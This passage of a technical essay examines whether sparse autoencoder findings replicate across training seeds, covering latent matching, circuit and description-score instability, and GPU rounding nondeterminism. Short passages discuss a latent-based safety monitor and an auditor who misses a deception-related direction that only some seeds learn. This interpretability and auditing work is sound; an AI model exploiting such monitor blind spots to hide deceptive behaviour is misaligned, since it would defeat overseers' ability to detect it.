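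With these predictions, one run can give some information about other seeds, but someone has to train on several seeds first to obtain the labels. The classifier may also need adjusting for a different model. One that Lim and colleagues fitted on Pythia 70M worked almost as well on larger Pythia models, but on GPT-2 small it did worse than chance until they rescaled the statistics for that model. An exact rerun gives the same six statistics and therefore the same prediction.

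### Claims about the dictionary in use

Some claims concern only one dictionary. For example, "Latent 12,314 is active on abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations" describes a particular SAE. Anyone who rebuilds that SAE can check the claim, and results from other seeds are irrelevant to it.

Such claims can matter a great deal in practice. Suppose a company runs a monitor that raises an alarm whenever a certain latent is active. The company needs to know how often the monitor catches the intended behaviour and how often it raises a false alarm. It needs new text to measure this, and training more SAEs would not help. Bouthillier and colleagues likewise concede that people who use an image classifier may care most about the particular trained copy they have, even though scientists usually want to know about the architecture.

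The objection therefore holds for the monitor, but only while the claim stays that narrow. If the company treats the absence of an alarm as proof that the model isn't engaging in the behaviour, it is making a claim about the model. The seed also matters if the company updates the language model and trains a new SAE for it, since the new dictionary may not contain a corresponding latent.

### Well-described latents without a match

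Latents that look meaningful but have no counterpart in another dictionary are the hardest cases for the proposal to fix the seed. Paulo and Belrose give several examples from two SAEs for Pythia 160M. Each row below shows a latent from the first SAE and its assigned partner in the second, with the detection scores of their descriptions.

| Cosine similarity | Latent in the first SAE | Score | Partner in the second SAE | Score |
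|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | country names in Supreme Court citations | 0.865 | characters inside longer words | 0.56 |
| 0.27 | "the" and other common words in legal and formal text | 0.91 | punctuation and short connecting words | 0.46 |
| 0.44 | abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations | 0.85 | punctuation marks | 0.49 |
| 0.97 | adverbs of frequency, such as "often" | 0.94 | adverbs of frequency | 0.99 |

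Paulo and Belrose chose the first three pairs because the first latent in each had a high score and its partner a low one, so these pairs are extreme examples. Most latents with low similarity had low or average scores, and the average over all latents was 0.72.

A latent like 12,314 may have no close match in the second SAE for several reasons. The model may have a direction for these country names that the second SAE failed to learn. Paulo and Belrose favour this kind of explanation and conclude that any single run probably misses some interpretable features. The second SAE may instead cover the same text with several latents, none of them close to the original. Or the original latent may belong to one of many equally good bases for a subspace.

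The latent may also reflect a pattern in the text that the model never learned to use. Gerasimov and colleagues still found latents with high detection scores in their control, a GPT-2 with random weights. Heap and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that high average scores do not guarantee that an SAE has recovered features the model learned and uses.

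Matched latents with low similarity probably do not represent the same concept. In *Position*, the May 2025 version of their paper on consistency, Song, Muhamed and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.12 averaged 1.7. These ratings do not show whether several latents together could serve the same function as one.

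An exact rerun can't distinguish between these explanations because it produces latent 12,314 with the same direction and description whichever one is true. A second seed doesn't settle the question either, because the model might still have the direction even if the latent is missing from the second dictionary.

One dictionary is enough to establish a weaker claim. If latent 12,314 reliably picks out these country names in new text, then the model's activation vector must contain enough information to recognise them, whatever dictionaries other seeds produce. This claim is weak because even a random network's activations contain a lot of information about the input. It takes more evidence to show that the model has a dedicated direction for country names in court citations, or that it uses one.

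#### The pragmatic view

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary should be treated as a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not as a complete list of the features the model uses. Some people take this to mean that consistency across seeds is an unrealistic goal. Song and colleagues reply that the right type of SAE can achieve high consistency, and that a decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable, even if it is incomplete.

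The pragmatic view that a dictionary is one of many useful decompositions is reasonable, but on that view, rebuilding the same dictionary from a fixed seed cannot confirm that the model "has" the dictionary's directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability, recommends describing SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition and reporting their stability across seeds.

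#### Exploratory work

Another objection is that exploratory research doesn't need replication. Someone who notices latent 12,314 while browsing a dictionary has a hypothesis, and requiring them to train several SAEs at that point would slow the work down. Song and colleagues accept that single-run exploration has value, as do Bouthillier and colleagues, who argue that machine learning needs both exploratory research and research that tests hypotheses.

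Bouthillier and colleagues give the example of batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. Its inventors said it worked by reducing shifts in the distribution of those signals. The technique proved very useful, and many researchers built on it, but later experiments undermined the explanation. Although the original paper was good exploratory work, its explanation needed a separate test.

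A fixed seed works well for exploration because it lets other people look at the same latent. Problems arise when a paper or audit presents an exploratory result as established. Song and colleagues want researchers to define how much stability is enough, and then measure it, when they make claims about causes, claim that a model is safe or claim to have found its true features.

They also consider the view that the field will adopt more consistent methods on its own. They reply that researchers often fail to report instability, and that shared measures would speed up progress. The July 2026 version of the paper still argues for making consistency a standard part of SAE evaluation, which suggests that the change had not happened on its own in the intervening year.

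### Claims that something is absent

A fixed seed is least helpful for negative findings. Suppose a model has a direction connected with deception, but SAEs learn it with only one seed in five. An auditor who trains one SAE has an 80% chance of missing it. If the auditor publishes the seed, everyone who reruns the code will also miss it, and their agreement may look like strong confirmation.

Finding the latent even once, by contrast, would show that an SAE can learn it from this model.

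In the masking test on GPT-2, removing the latents that depend on the seed had little effect on reconstruction or prediction. This is a good reason to think those latents hardly matter to the dictionary as a whole, though not necessarily to a particular interpretability finding.

Dismissing unstable latents works less well when an auditor is searching for one particular direction. The auditor needs other seeds, or a predictor trained on them, to know that a latent is unstable. If the search finds nothing, there is no latent to examine. Unstable directions may also be useful. Gerasimov and colleagues built SAEs from latents that had appeared with most seeds and then trained them a little further. Some of the latents drifted towards directions that fewer seeds would have produced, which suggests that these directions help with reconstruction.

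### Counts

Findings about how many latents of a certain kind exist can be stable even when much of the dictionary changes. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares SAEs of several sizes and calls a latent persistent if it has matches in all the larger dictionaries. In an SAE with 32,768 latents, only 54.5% of them had a match in an SAE of the same size trained with another seed. Yet the share of persistent latents was almost identical in the two SAEs, at 48.5% and 48.8%.

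The persistent latents in the two SAEs may be largely the same, because a latent that reappears in larger dictionaries is also likely to reappear with another seed. But a count can be reproducible even when the list of latents counted is not. For example, two dictionaries could each contain 50 latents about legal language and share only 20 of them.

Even a count that is stable across seeds may be weak evidence about the model, because it can depend heavily on the configuration. The number of persistent latents was 303 in a dictionary of 512, 2,974 in one of 4,096 and 15,881 in one of 32,768. A published configuration fixes the dictionary size along with the seed, so rerunning it would not reveal this dependence.

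### Effects of removing a latent

Researchers often test a latent by ablation, which means subtracting its contribution from the model's activations and observing how the output changes. Subtracting those particular vectors has the same effect on the model whichever seed produced them. But researchers usually want to make a more general claim, such as that the model relies on a certain concept to produce a certain behaviour. If that claim is true, ablating the corresponding latent from another dictionary should have about the same effect.

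Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision encoders, which are networks that turn images into vectors. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and sampled 128 latents from each SAE. Every sampled latent had a one-to-one match in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. If removing a latent changes the encoder's output by $\delta$ and removing its match changes it by $\delta'$, the error is

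$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

where the sums run over a set of test images. A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25. For example, a match whose removal had the right kind of effect at half the strength would just pass.

Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used a second SAE whose directions had stayed random, so the agreement was not accidental. The results show that the pass rate can vary greatly with the layer, the model and the size of the dictionary. They are for images, and language models may give different percentages.

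Li could predict most of the outcomes from the similarity of the two latents, but only by requiring a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. The usual matching threshold of 0.7 is probably too low for claims about causal effects.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) explains why two latents with similar directions may not be the same feature. Latents can match in direction, in the inputs that activate them or in their effect on the output, and matching in one of these ways does not guarantee matching in the others. The paper constructs SAEs that reconstruct their data perfectly but contain latents with identical directions that are never active together. It also constructs latents at right angles that are always active together.

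For small changes, and if the rest of the network acts like a fixed linear function, the similarity of two latents' effects is

$$s_{\text{causal}} = \rho_{\text{act}} \times \cos(Jd,\, Jd').$$

Here $\rho_{\text{act}}$ is the similarity of their activations, $d$ and $d'$ are their directions, and $J$ is the matrix that turns a change in the activations into a change in the output. If the activations have a similarity of 0.6 and the transformed directions have a cosine of 0.9, the effects have a similarity of only 0.54. Lim and colleagues say that their matched latents, which were active on the same text, would still need tests like Li's to show that they play the same causal role.

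### Circuits

A circuit is a set of components and connections in a network that together carry out a task. Researchers sometimes trace circuits through the latents of a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. If the latents change with the seed, the circuit may change too.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that, in a comparison between two seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, only about 22,000 of a transcoder's million latents had a match, or roughly 2%. The share may be higher among latents in a circuit, because researchers choose them for their large effects and the masking test suggests that stable latents matter more. Still, a circuit diagram with a dozen latents could easily include some that another seed would not produce.

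Song and colleagues argue that circuits built from unstable latents are suspect, in reply to critics who see the stability of individual latents as a distraction from understanding circuits and higher-level concepts. This seems right for a circuit defined by particular latents, but a broader conclusion can sometimes hold when the dictionary changes. *PhysSAE* (2026) examines networks trained to solve physics equations. SAEs trained with different seeds on the same network had an average similarity of only about 0.35, yet the paper's measure of how localised the causal effects were remained stable across different seeds of the physics networks. This evidence is indirect because the stability was not across SAE seeds, but it suggests that researchers should test the conclusion as well as the latents.

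#### Variation with the model and components fixed

A fixed dictionary would not make circuits stable, because finding a circuit involves further choices. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied these choices without SAEs in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. Their circuits consisted of connections between the components of three language models, including GPT-2 small, and the models stayed the same throughout.

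The usual method starts with an input $x$ and a corrupted version $x'$. In one standard task, the model completes a sentence with a year that has to be later than one mentioned before, and the corrupted sentence contains a different year. The researcher runs the model on $x$ but gives one connection $e$ the value it would have had on $x'$. The importance of the connection is the resulting change in the output:

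$$S(e) = Y\bigl(x,\, M_e(x')\bigr) - Y\bigl(x,\, M_e(x)\bigr).$$

$M_e$ is the value that passes through the connection, and $Y$ is a measure of the output, such as the probability of a correct answer. The researcher averages the scores over many inputs and uses them to select a small set of connections as the circuit.

The scores varied a lot from one input to another. Even when Méloux and colleagues computed them exactly, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With the faster approximation that researchers commonly use, it was often larger than the mean.

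To see how this affected the circuits, they created 100 new datasets by drawing examples from the original one with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each. They compared circuits by dividing the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, at which two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections.

Changing the method could have a much larger effect. In one comparison on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of the same method found circuits with 28 and 10 connections for the year task. Their overlap was 0.086, or three shared connections. Yet the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, with error rates of 19% and 20%.

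Méloux and colleagues point out that a single correct circuit may exist despite the instability, since some of the instability may come from small datasets or crude approximations. They also tested only three fairly simple tasks. But a search for circuits among SAE latents also scores components, combines the scores and selects among the components, so it is open to the same problems. Fixing the seed that selects the examples would make the circuit repeatable, but the circuit would still depend just as much on those examples.

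### Scores for descriptions

Descriptions of latents vary as well. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) used trained SAEs for Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B and changed only how they described and scored the latents. They varied the text collection, the random draw of example passages, the language model that wrote the descriptions, and the wording of the same description.

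They used four scores. Simulation measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activation on each token from the description. Detection is the same passage-level test that Paulo and Belrose used, and fuzzing tests whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are the right ones. Purity measures whether strong activations occur only for the concept described.

To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation,

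$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 would mean that each latent always gets the same score. Values below 0.5 count as poor, and estimates can fall slightly below zero when there is no consistency at all. The results for Pythia 160M were:

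| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

A low value for a change of text collection may be legitimate, because a latent for legal citations would rarely activate on computer code. That explanation doesn't apply to a new random draw from the same collection. After such a draw, the ten latents with the highest simulation, detection or purity scores overlapped with the previous top ten about as much as they would by chance.

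On Pythia, the detection scores of individual latents rose and fell across the four text collections, but the average stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 and so did not show these changes. A statement such as "the average detection score of this SAE is about 0.67" may therefore be much more reliable than a list of its most interpretable latents.

The study covers one layer per model and at most 267 latents per condition, and it uses the same language model for all scoring. Van der Ben and colleagues do not claim the figures apply to every setup.

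Paulo and Belrose scored each description on 200 passages. Latent 12,314 scored 0.865, with a standard error of about 0.02 from the choice of passages alone, so its score is well above the average of 0.72. But they selected this latent partly because its score was high, so a new set of passages would probably give a somewhat lower one. Rerunning the original evaluation with every seed fixed would not test for this, because it would reuse the same passages and give 0.865 again.

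## Why the same seed can give a different dictionary on a GPU

The argument about exact reruns depends on getting the same dictionary when training again with the same seed. Strictly, this requires bitwise reproducibility, meaning that the outputs of two runs match in every bit. A seed does not guarantee this because it does not control the order in which a GPU adds and rounds numbers. Researchers call the resulting differences between runs GPU nondeterminism.

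### Rounding and the order of additions

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant digits with an exponent. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates the resulting rounding with three decimal digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but a computer limited to three digits rounds it to 1,250.

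The common 32-bit format has 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing:

$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0,$$
$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1.$$

Longer lists can have more possible totals. Adding 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1 from left to right gives 1. Adding the two large numbers first gives 2, which is correct, and adding the two ones first, then the large numbers one at a time, gives 0. With only two numbers the order makes no difference, because $a + b$ and $b + a$ round to the same value.

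Most differences are far smaller than in this example. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues shuffled lists of a million random numbers and added them up in 64-bit arithmetic, and the totals changed by less than a trillionth (*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, 2024). But even tiny differences break bitwise reproducibility, and they are common. Thinking Machines shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times and got 102 different totals. Many AI systems use 16-bit formats, which round much more coarsely than 64-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, for example, 256 + 1 gives 256.

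### Atomic adds and fixed orders

A GPU has many cores that work at the same time without waiting for each other. The programs that run on them are called kernels. Suppose 100 cores each hold one number and a kernel needs the total. It can use an atomic add, in which each core adds its number to a shared total in a single uninterruptible step. No number gets lost, but the order of the additions depends on which cores finish first, and the seed does not control that timing.

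The alternative is to fix the order in advance. The kernel can split the 100 numbers into five groups of 20, give each group to one core, and then add the five subtotals in a set sequence. Another fixed method adds numbers in pairs. For a list of $n$ numbers, it first computes

$$t_i = x_i + x_{i+n/2} \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n/2,$$

and then does the same with the results until one number is left. For the four numbers above, this adds the first to the third and the second to the fourth, and the total is 2 every time. If the same numbers are in the order 100,000,000, 1, 1, −100,000,000, the total is 0 every time. A fixed order makes the rounding error repeatable without making it smaller.

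Fixing the order of additions slows a plain sum little, if at all. Shanmugavelu and colleagues timed several ways of adding about four million numbers. The fastest fixed-order method took 0.2% longer than the fastest atomic method on one Nvidia GPU and 4.5% longer on a newer one. On an AMD GPU, a fixed-order method was the fastest.

### Most GPU operations repeat exactly

Most matrix multiplication kernels give identical results on every run, even though a GPU's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits each time. The common explanation that finishing order makes all GPU results vary a little is therefore overstated. Finishing order can change a result when cores use atomic adds to update a shared total, but computing a language model's output normally involves none. There are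 usually enough sums for each core to compute whole ones by itself, and where there aren't, libraries mostly split the sums in a fixed way.

The shape of the matrices often does change the result. Thinking Machines multiplied a single row by a matrix, then multiplied 2,048 rows, including that one, by the same matrix. The two results for the shared row differed by as much as 1,669. The difference is so large because the test adds products of up to a million that mostly cancel. With only one row, many cores would be idle, so the library may divide each sum among several cores, which changes how the additions are grouped. Each multiplication still gives exactly the same result when repeated.

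*Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in image generators. On one type of GPU, exact repeats of a run with the Emu3.5 model gave identical images for all 100 prompts, but no image generated in a batch matched the one generated alone from the same prompt. Changing the type of GPU also changed the images. The effect varied by model, and one of the six tested, HiDream-O1, gave identical images alone and in a batch in two of the three number formats.

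Batch shapes on a public server vary with the number of users. An SAE training run has the same shapes every time unless someone changes the settings, which people often have to do. The documentation of EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, a public SAE trainer, gives an example that splits each minibatch into two microbatches to save memory and accumulates gradients over eight minibatches. Someone with a smaller GPU might use four microbatches. That would change the rounding even though the mathematics is the same, so the published configuration needs to include the microbatch size.

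Reproducing the dictionary also requires using the same number of GPUs. When several GPUs each process part of a batch, the software adds up their gradients. Changing the number of GPUs changes how the gradients are grouped in that sum, which can change the result. Even with the same number of GPUs, the result can differ between runs if the order of the sum isn't fixed. Thinking Machines note that some recent Nvidia hardware fixes this order.

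Autotuning can change the result even on the same machine. The software times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, which can differ between runs because timings fluctuate slightly. PyTorch's documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026) describes this for convolutions, which SAEs don't normally use, but PyTorch's compiler also tunes matrix multiplications and sums this way.

The same documentation warns that results may differ between PyTorch releases and between platforms. For example, in a 2026 forum thread, *Embedding became non-deterministic in PyTorch 2.11*, a user who upgraded from version 2.8 to 2.12 reported that some models no longer trained identically from run to run. The user traced this to a faster kernel for the gradient of an embedding table, a matrix whose rows are looked up by number. A PyTorch developer replied that operations are guaranteed to be deterministic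 (to always give the same output for the same input) only when a special setting is on.

### One training step of an SAE

The risk is different in each part of a training step:

| Part of the step | Repeats on the same setup? | What can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| computing the model's activations | normally | batch shape, attention kernel, type of GPU |
| encoding | normally | batch shape, type of GPU |
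| TopK selection | if its inputs repeat | near-ties, division of latents among GPUs |
| sparse decoding | depends on the kernel | atomic adds |
| adding gradients into decoder rows | depends on the kernel | atomic adds, microbatches, number of GPUs |

#### Activations and encoding

The step begins by running the language model on text. PyTorch offers several kernels for attention, the part of a model that combines information from different tokens. Each kernel is deterministic, but they add numbers in different orders, so their outputs may not match bit for bit.

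Three of the four also compute gradients nondeterministically by default. This can affect end-to-end SAEs, which learn partly from how their reconstructions change the language model's output, so their gradients pass through the model's later layers. It doesn't affect ordinary SAE training, which sends no gradients through the model.

A mistake in seeding can look like GPU nondeterminism. PyTorch, Python and the numerical library NumPy have separate random number generators, so a program that uses all three needs to seed each one. Processes that load data in parallel may also need seeds.

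Saving the activations once and sharing the files would remove this part of the problem, though the files can be very large.

Encoding is an ordinary matrix multiplication, so it normally gives exactly the same result when its inputs and shapes are the same. Gao and colleagues found that encoding accounted for much of the remaining computation after they optimised the other parts of the training step.

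#### TopK selection

TopK can turn a tiny rounding difference in the encoder into a different set of active latents, even though it only compares numbers and does no rounding itself. Suppose $k = 64$ and the 64th and 65th largest activations on a token are 0.5000001 and 0.5000000. If the encoder rounds slightly differently in a second run and reverses their order, a different latent becomes active and a different decoder row receives a gradient.

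How a dictionary is split among GPUs can also change which latents are selected, even with exact arithmetic. Gao and colleagues divided their largest SAE 512 ways and, to reduce communication, limited how many candidates each part could contribute. If too many of the largest activations belong to one part, the limit excludes some of them.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, avoid this by collecting the $K$ largest candidates from each GPU, where $K$ is the total number to select. The overall $K$ largest must be among them. The same study describes BatchTopK, a variant that selects the largest activations across a whole batch. The latents chosen for one token then depend on the other tokens in the batch, so changing the microbatch size can change the selection.

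#### Sparse decoding

The decoder sums $k$ directions for each token. Each token has its own output, so a kernel can assign that output to one group of cores and add the directions in a fixed order. This doesn't require atomic adds, though some kernels use them.

Zhuo and colleagues timed three decoding methods while training cross-layer transcoders on 128 GPUs. The latents of these transcoders help predict the MLP outputs of several layers. The first method fills in all the zeros and does an ordinary matrix multiplication. Training steps with this method took 0.552 seconds. The second looks up only the active directions and adds them with PyTorch's `index_add`, which relies on atomic adds. Steps with this method took 0.436 seconds. The third combines the lookup, scaling and sum in one kernel, `embedding_bag`, which needs no atomic adds. It was the fastest, at 0.355 seconds per step.

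#### Adding gradients into decoder rows

A fixed order is harder to arrange when the gradients are computed. If the loss is the squared reconstruction error summed over the tokens $t$ in a batch, the gradient for the direction of latent $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_i} = \sum_{t} 2\,z_{t,i}\,(\hat{h}_t - h_t).$$

A latent's decoder direction receives gradient contributions only from tokens on which the latent is active. With 8,192 tokens, 64 active latents per token and 16,384 latents, each latent receives 32 contributions on average. Code usually stores each direction as a row of the decoder, so all of a latent's contributions have to be added to the same row of the gradient.

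The kernel starts with a list of active latents for each token, but this sum needs a list of tokens for each latent. The simplest method is to process many tokens at once and add each contribution to the right row with an atomic add, so the order of the additions can vary from run to run. This doesn't change the sum for a latent that is active on only one or two tokens in the batch, because the order of two additions to an empty row doesn't matter.

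A fixed-order kernel can instead sort the contributions by latent and use one core to add up each row. Another solution is to store the activations with all their zeros and use ordinary matrix multiplication, but this takes far more computation. Gao and colleagues calculate that exploiting sparsity can make a training step up to six times more efficient.

The encoder's gradients have the same problem, since the gradient for each latent's encoder weights also sums contributions from every token on which the latent is active. The optimiser then updates each weight separately. With most optimisers, this update is unlikely to introduce new differences, but it carries any earlier ones into the weights and so into the next training step.

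### Whether public SAE code uses atomic adds

Some published code for sparse dictionaries, such as the `index_add` method of Zhuo and colleagues, uses atomic adds. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the best-known SAE kernels do too. Gao and colleagues describe one kernel that multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one and handles the reconstruction and the gradients of both weight matrices, but they do not say how it combines contributions to the same row.

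Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues built on that code in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) and reduced the time per training step from 10.5 to 9.9 milliseconds. They report speed and memory use but not whether repeated runs match, so anyone relying on a fixed seed should search the kernel code for atomic operations.

Even kernels that avoid atomic adds in decoding may use them for gradients. Older PyTorch documentation listed `embedding_bag` among the operations whose gradients used atomic adds. The current list of nondeterministic operations includes its gradient only for a mode that takes maximums instead of sums. This suggests that the gradient for ordinary sums is now deterministic, but the list has been incomplete before, since it omitted the embedding gradient when the forum user ran into trouble with it.

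Code that uses atomic adds can still give the same result every time. *k sparse autoencoder*, a public implementation of a TopK SAE, uses PyTorch's `scatter_add_` to count how often each latent is active, which helps identify dead latents. *Speeding up JumpReLU SAE inference with custom Triton* describes a kernel that counts active latents with atomic adds. These counts don't vary because whole numbers of this size add up exactly in any order.

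### PyTorch's deterministic mode

The usual remedy is a PyTorch setting that makes operations use deterministic algorithms. According to PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* documentation, operations that have a deterministic version switch to it, including `index_add`, `scatter_add_` and the embedding gradient. Operations without one stop the program with an error. The setting also turns off much of the compiler's autotuning.

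The guarantee applies only to the same software on the same hardware. It also covers only PyTorch's own operations, so a custom SAE kernel with an atomic add would normally run as before, without an error. Under a milder version of the setting, which gives warnings instead of errors, the faster attention kernels still compute gradients nondeterministically. PyTorch 2.9 also required users to set the environment variable `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG` to make some operations repeatable.

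PyTorch's documentation on determinism is not always reliable. Its reproducibility notes from May 2026 include an example in which `index_add` raises an error in deterministic mode, but the page for that setting lists `index_add` as having a deterministic version. The example is probably out of date, since Shanmugavelu and colleagues timed a deterministic version in 2024. They also got an error from a related operation that the documentation then described as deterministic.

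Their measurements show how much the setting can matter. They trained a small network to classify 2,708 scientific papers by topic, using citations between the papers, with `index_add` as the only source of nondeterminism. No two of the thousand runs produced the same weights, although the final losses were similar.

Deterministic mode solved the problem but increased training time from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds. On an array of a million numbers, `index_add` took 161 microseconds instead of 12.8. These figures are for 2024 software and a network with an unusual number of operations like `index_add`.

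The slowdown for an SAE would depend on how much of each step's time is spent on the affected operations. If `index_add` took a tenth of that time and slowed by the same factor, the step would take about 2.2 times as long. The faster `embedding_bag` method of Zhuo and colleagues suggests that a better kernel may avoid much of this slowdown.

### Identical results on different hardware

Deterministic mode doesn't help an auditor whose GPU differs from the developer's. Getting the same dictionary on both GPUs requires kernels that add numbers in the same order on every type of GPU. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of such kernels, called RepOps, built so that clients could check whether outside companies had run a computation correctly.

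Each entry of a matrix product is a sum,

$$C_{ij} = \sum_{m} A_{im} B_{mj}.$$

RepOps computes different entries in parallel but adds the terms within each entry one after another. This uses the hardware less fully than Nvidia's own kernels do. The cost depends heavily on the model and the GPU:

| Training with RepOps | Extra time on an A100 GPU (40 GB) | Extra time on a T4 GPU (16 GB) |
|---|---|---|
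| Llama-1B | 67% | 374% |
| DistilBERT | 312% | 258% |

Arun and colleagues suggest that the smaller DistilBERT does worse because it has less work to run in parallel and because they had not optimised some of its operations. RepOps took roughly 30% to 60% longer on large matrix multiplications, which make up most of SAE training. But a TopK SAE would also need reproducible kernels for selecting latents and, if it exploits sparsity, for decoding and gradients. The published version of RepOps covers the operations in DistilBERT and the Llama models. It supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, which rules out the largest dictionaries.

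Microsoft's RepDL, an earlier library, also fixes the order of operations. A different method, by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, does the arithmetic at higher precision, rounds the results and records the rounding decisions that could go either way, so that someone repeating the run on other hardware can make the same ones. According to Arun and colleagues, this made training GPT-2 only 20% to 40% slower, but it produced 18 megabytes of records per step for the version with 1.5 billion parameters. A run of 100,000 steps would produce 1.8 terabytes.

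Batch-invariant kernels keep the order of additions the same for every batch size. According to Conde and colleagues, the language model servers vLLM and SGLang now include them. These kernels could make a language model's activations independent of batch size, but they would not remove differences caused by the type of GPU or by later steps in SAE training.

A team can test whichever remedy it chooses by training twice from the same seed and comparing the weights bit by bit. The test should use the full batch size and the final software. Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that nondeterministic operations varied more often on larger inputs, so two small trial runs may match even when two full-size runs would not.

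## How far rounding differences can move a trained dictionary

Two dictionaries trained from the same seed can differ in some bits and still be the same for most purposes. Whether the difference matters depends on whether the goal is to reproduce the exact bits, the latents or the finding.

### Bits, latents and findings

Identical bits are the strictest standard. Matching latents are a much looser one, since the usual threshold is a cosine of only 0.7. Suppose a second run adds to a latent's direction an error at right angles to it and $\epsilon$ times as long. The similarity between the old and new directions is then

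$$\cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}}.$$

If a dictionary direction gains a perpendicular error $\epsilon$ times its length, the cosine similarity between the original and changed directions is $1/\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}$. For $\epsilon = 0.001$, the similarity is 0.9999995. It falls below 0.7 only when $\epsilon$ exceeds 1.02, where the error is longer than the original direction. Rounding to 32 bits changes a number by at most about 6 parts in 100 million, so training would have to amplify that error about 17 million times to push the similarity below 0.7 and lose the match.

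Two dictionaries give the same finding if people who study them separately reach the same conclusion about the language model. This can happen even when the bits differ. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE latents, compares hashes of its result files to check that reruns agree. The first two reruns used the same seeds, a single processor thread and PyTorch's deterministic mode. Their hashes differed, but all the scientific numbers were identical. After that mismatch was fixed, the Windows and Linux builds of one PyTorch version still gave different hashes.

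A finding can also hold when the latents change. *SALVE* (2025) describes ten autoencoders trained on the same classifier with different seeds. Each learned a distinct set of latents, but editing those latents to suppress a class gave nearly identical curves for all ten, and the same classes were hardest to suppress.

Even a bit-for-bit identical dictionary can score differently when it is evaluated again, because evaluations use their own random seeds. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports results from running each evaluation in a standard suite five times on one Gemma Scope SAE. Scores for automatic descriptions barely changed. But on one test of whether removing a few latents affects only the intended concept, the standard deviation was 16% to 39% of the mean in the settings with the fewest latents.

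### One bit in one weight

Training can greatly amplify tiny differences. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) varied one source of randomness in an image classifier at a time over 100 training runs and held the rest constant. They controlled each source with its own seed, except GPU nondeterminism, which has no seed. They switched that on or off in cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural network operations.

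In a further set of runs, they switched off all randomness and changed one randomly chosen weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that 32-bit numbers allow. These are the results for a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Images on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
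| Order of the training images | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| GPU nondeterminism | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All sources together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Changing one bit therefore had about as much effect as using a new set of initial weights. Summers and Dinneen found the same pattern in a small language model. The classifiers' accuracies were all close to 90%, so a claim about average accuracy would hold in any of these runs, but the classification of a particular photograph would often differ between them.

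In one pair of runs, the changed weight was −0.0066514308 in the first and −0.0066514313 in the second. The accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end the gap had shrunk to 0.12 points, but the networks were different.

Summers and Dinneen summarise this amplification as a condition number, the change in the result divided by the change in the initial weight. It was $1.8 \times 10^7$ for the test loss and $2.6 \times 10^8$ for accuracy in percentage points. These figures come from a single pair of runs and don't work as general multipliers. Replacing every initial weight causes about the same variation as flipping one bit, so the variation seems to have an upper limit that even the smallest change reaches.

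### Repeated runs with a fixed seed

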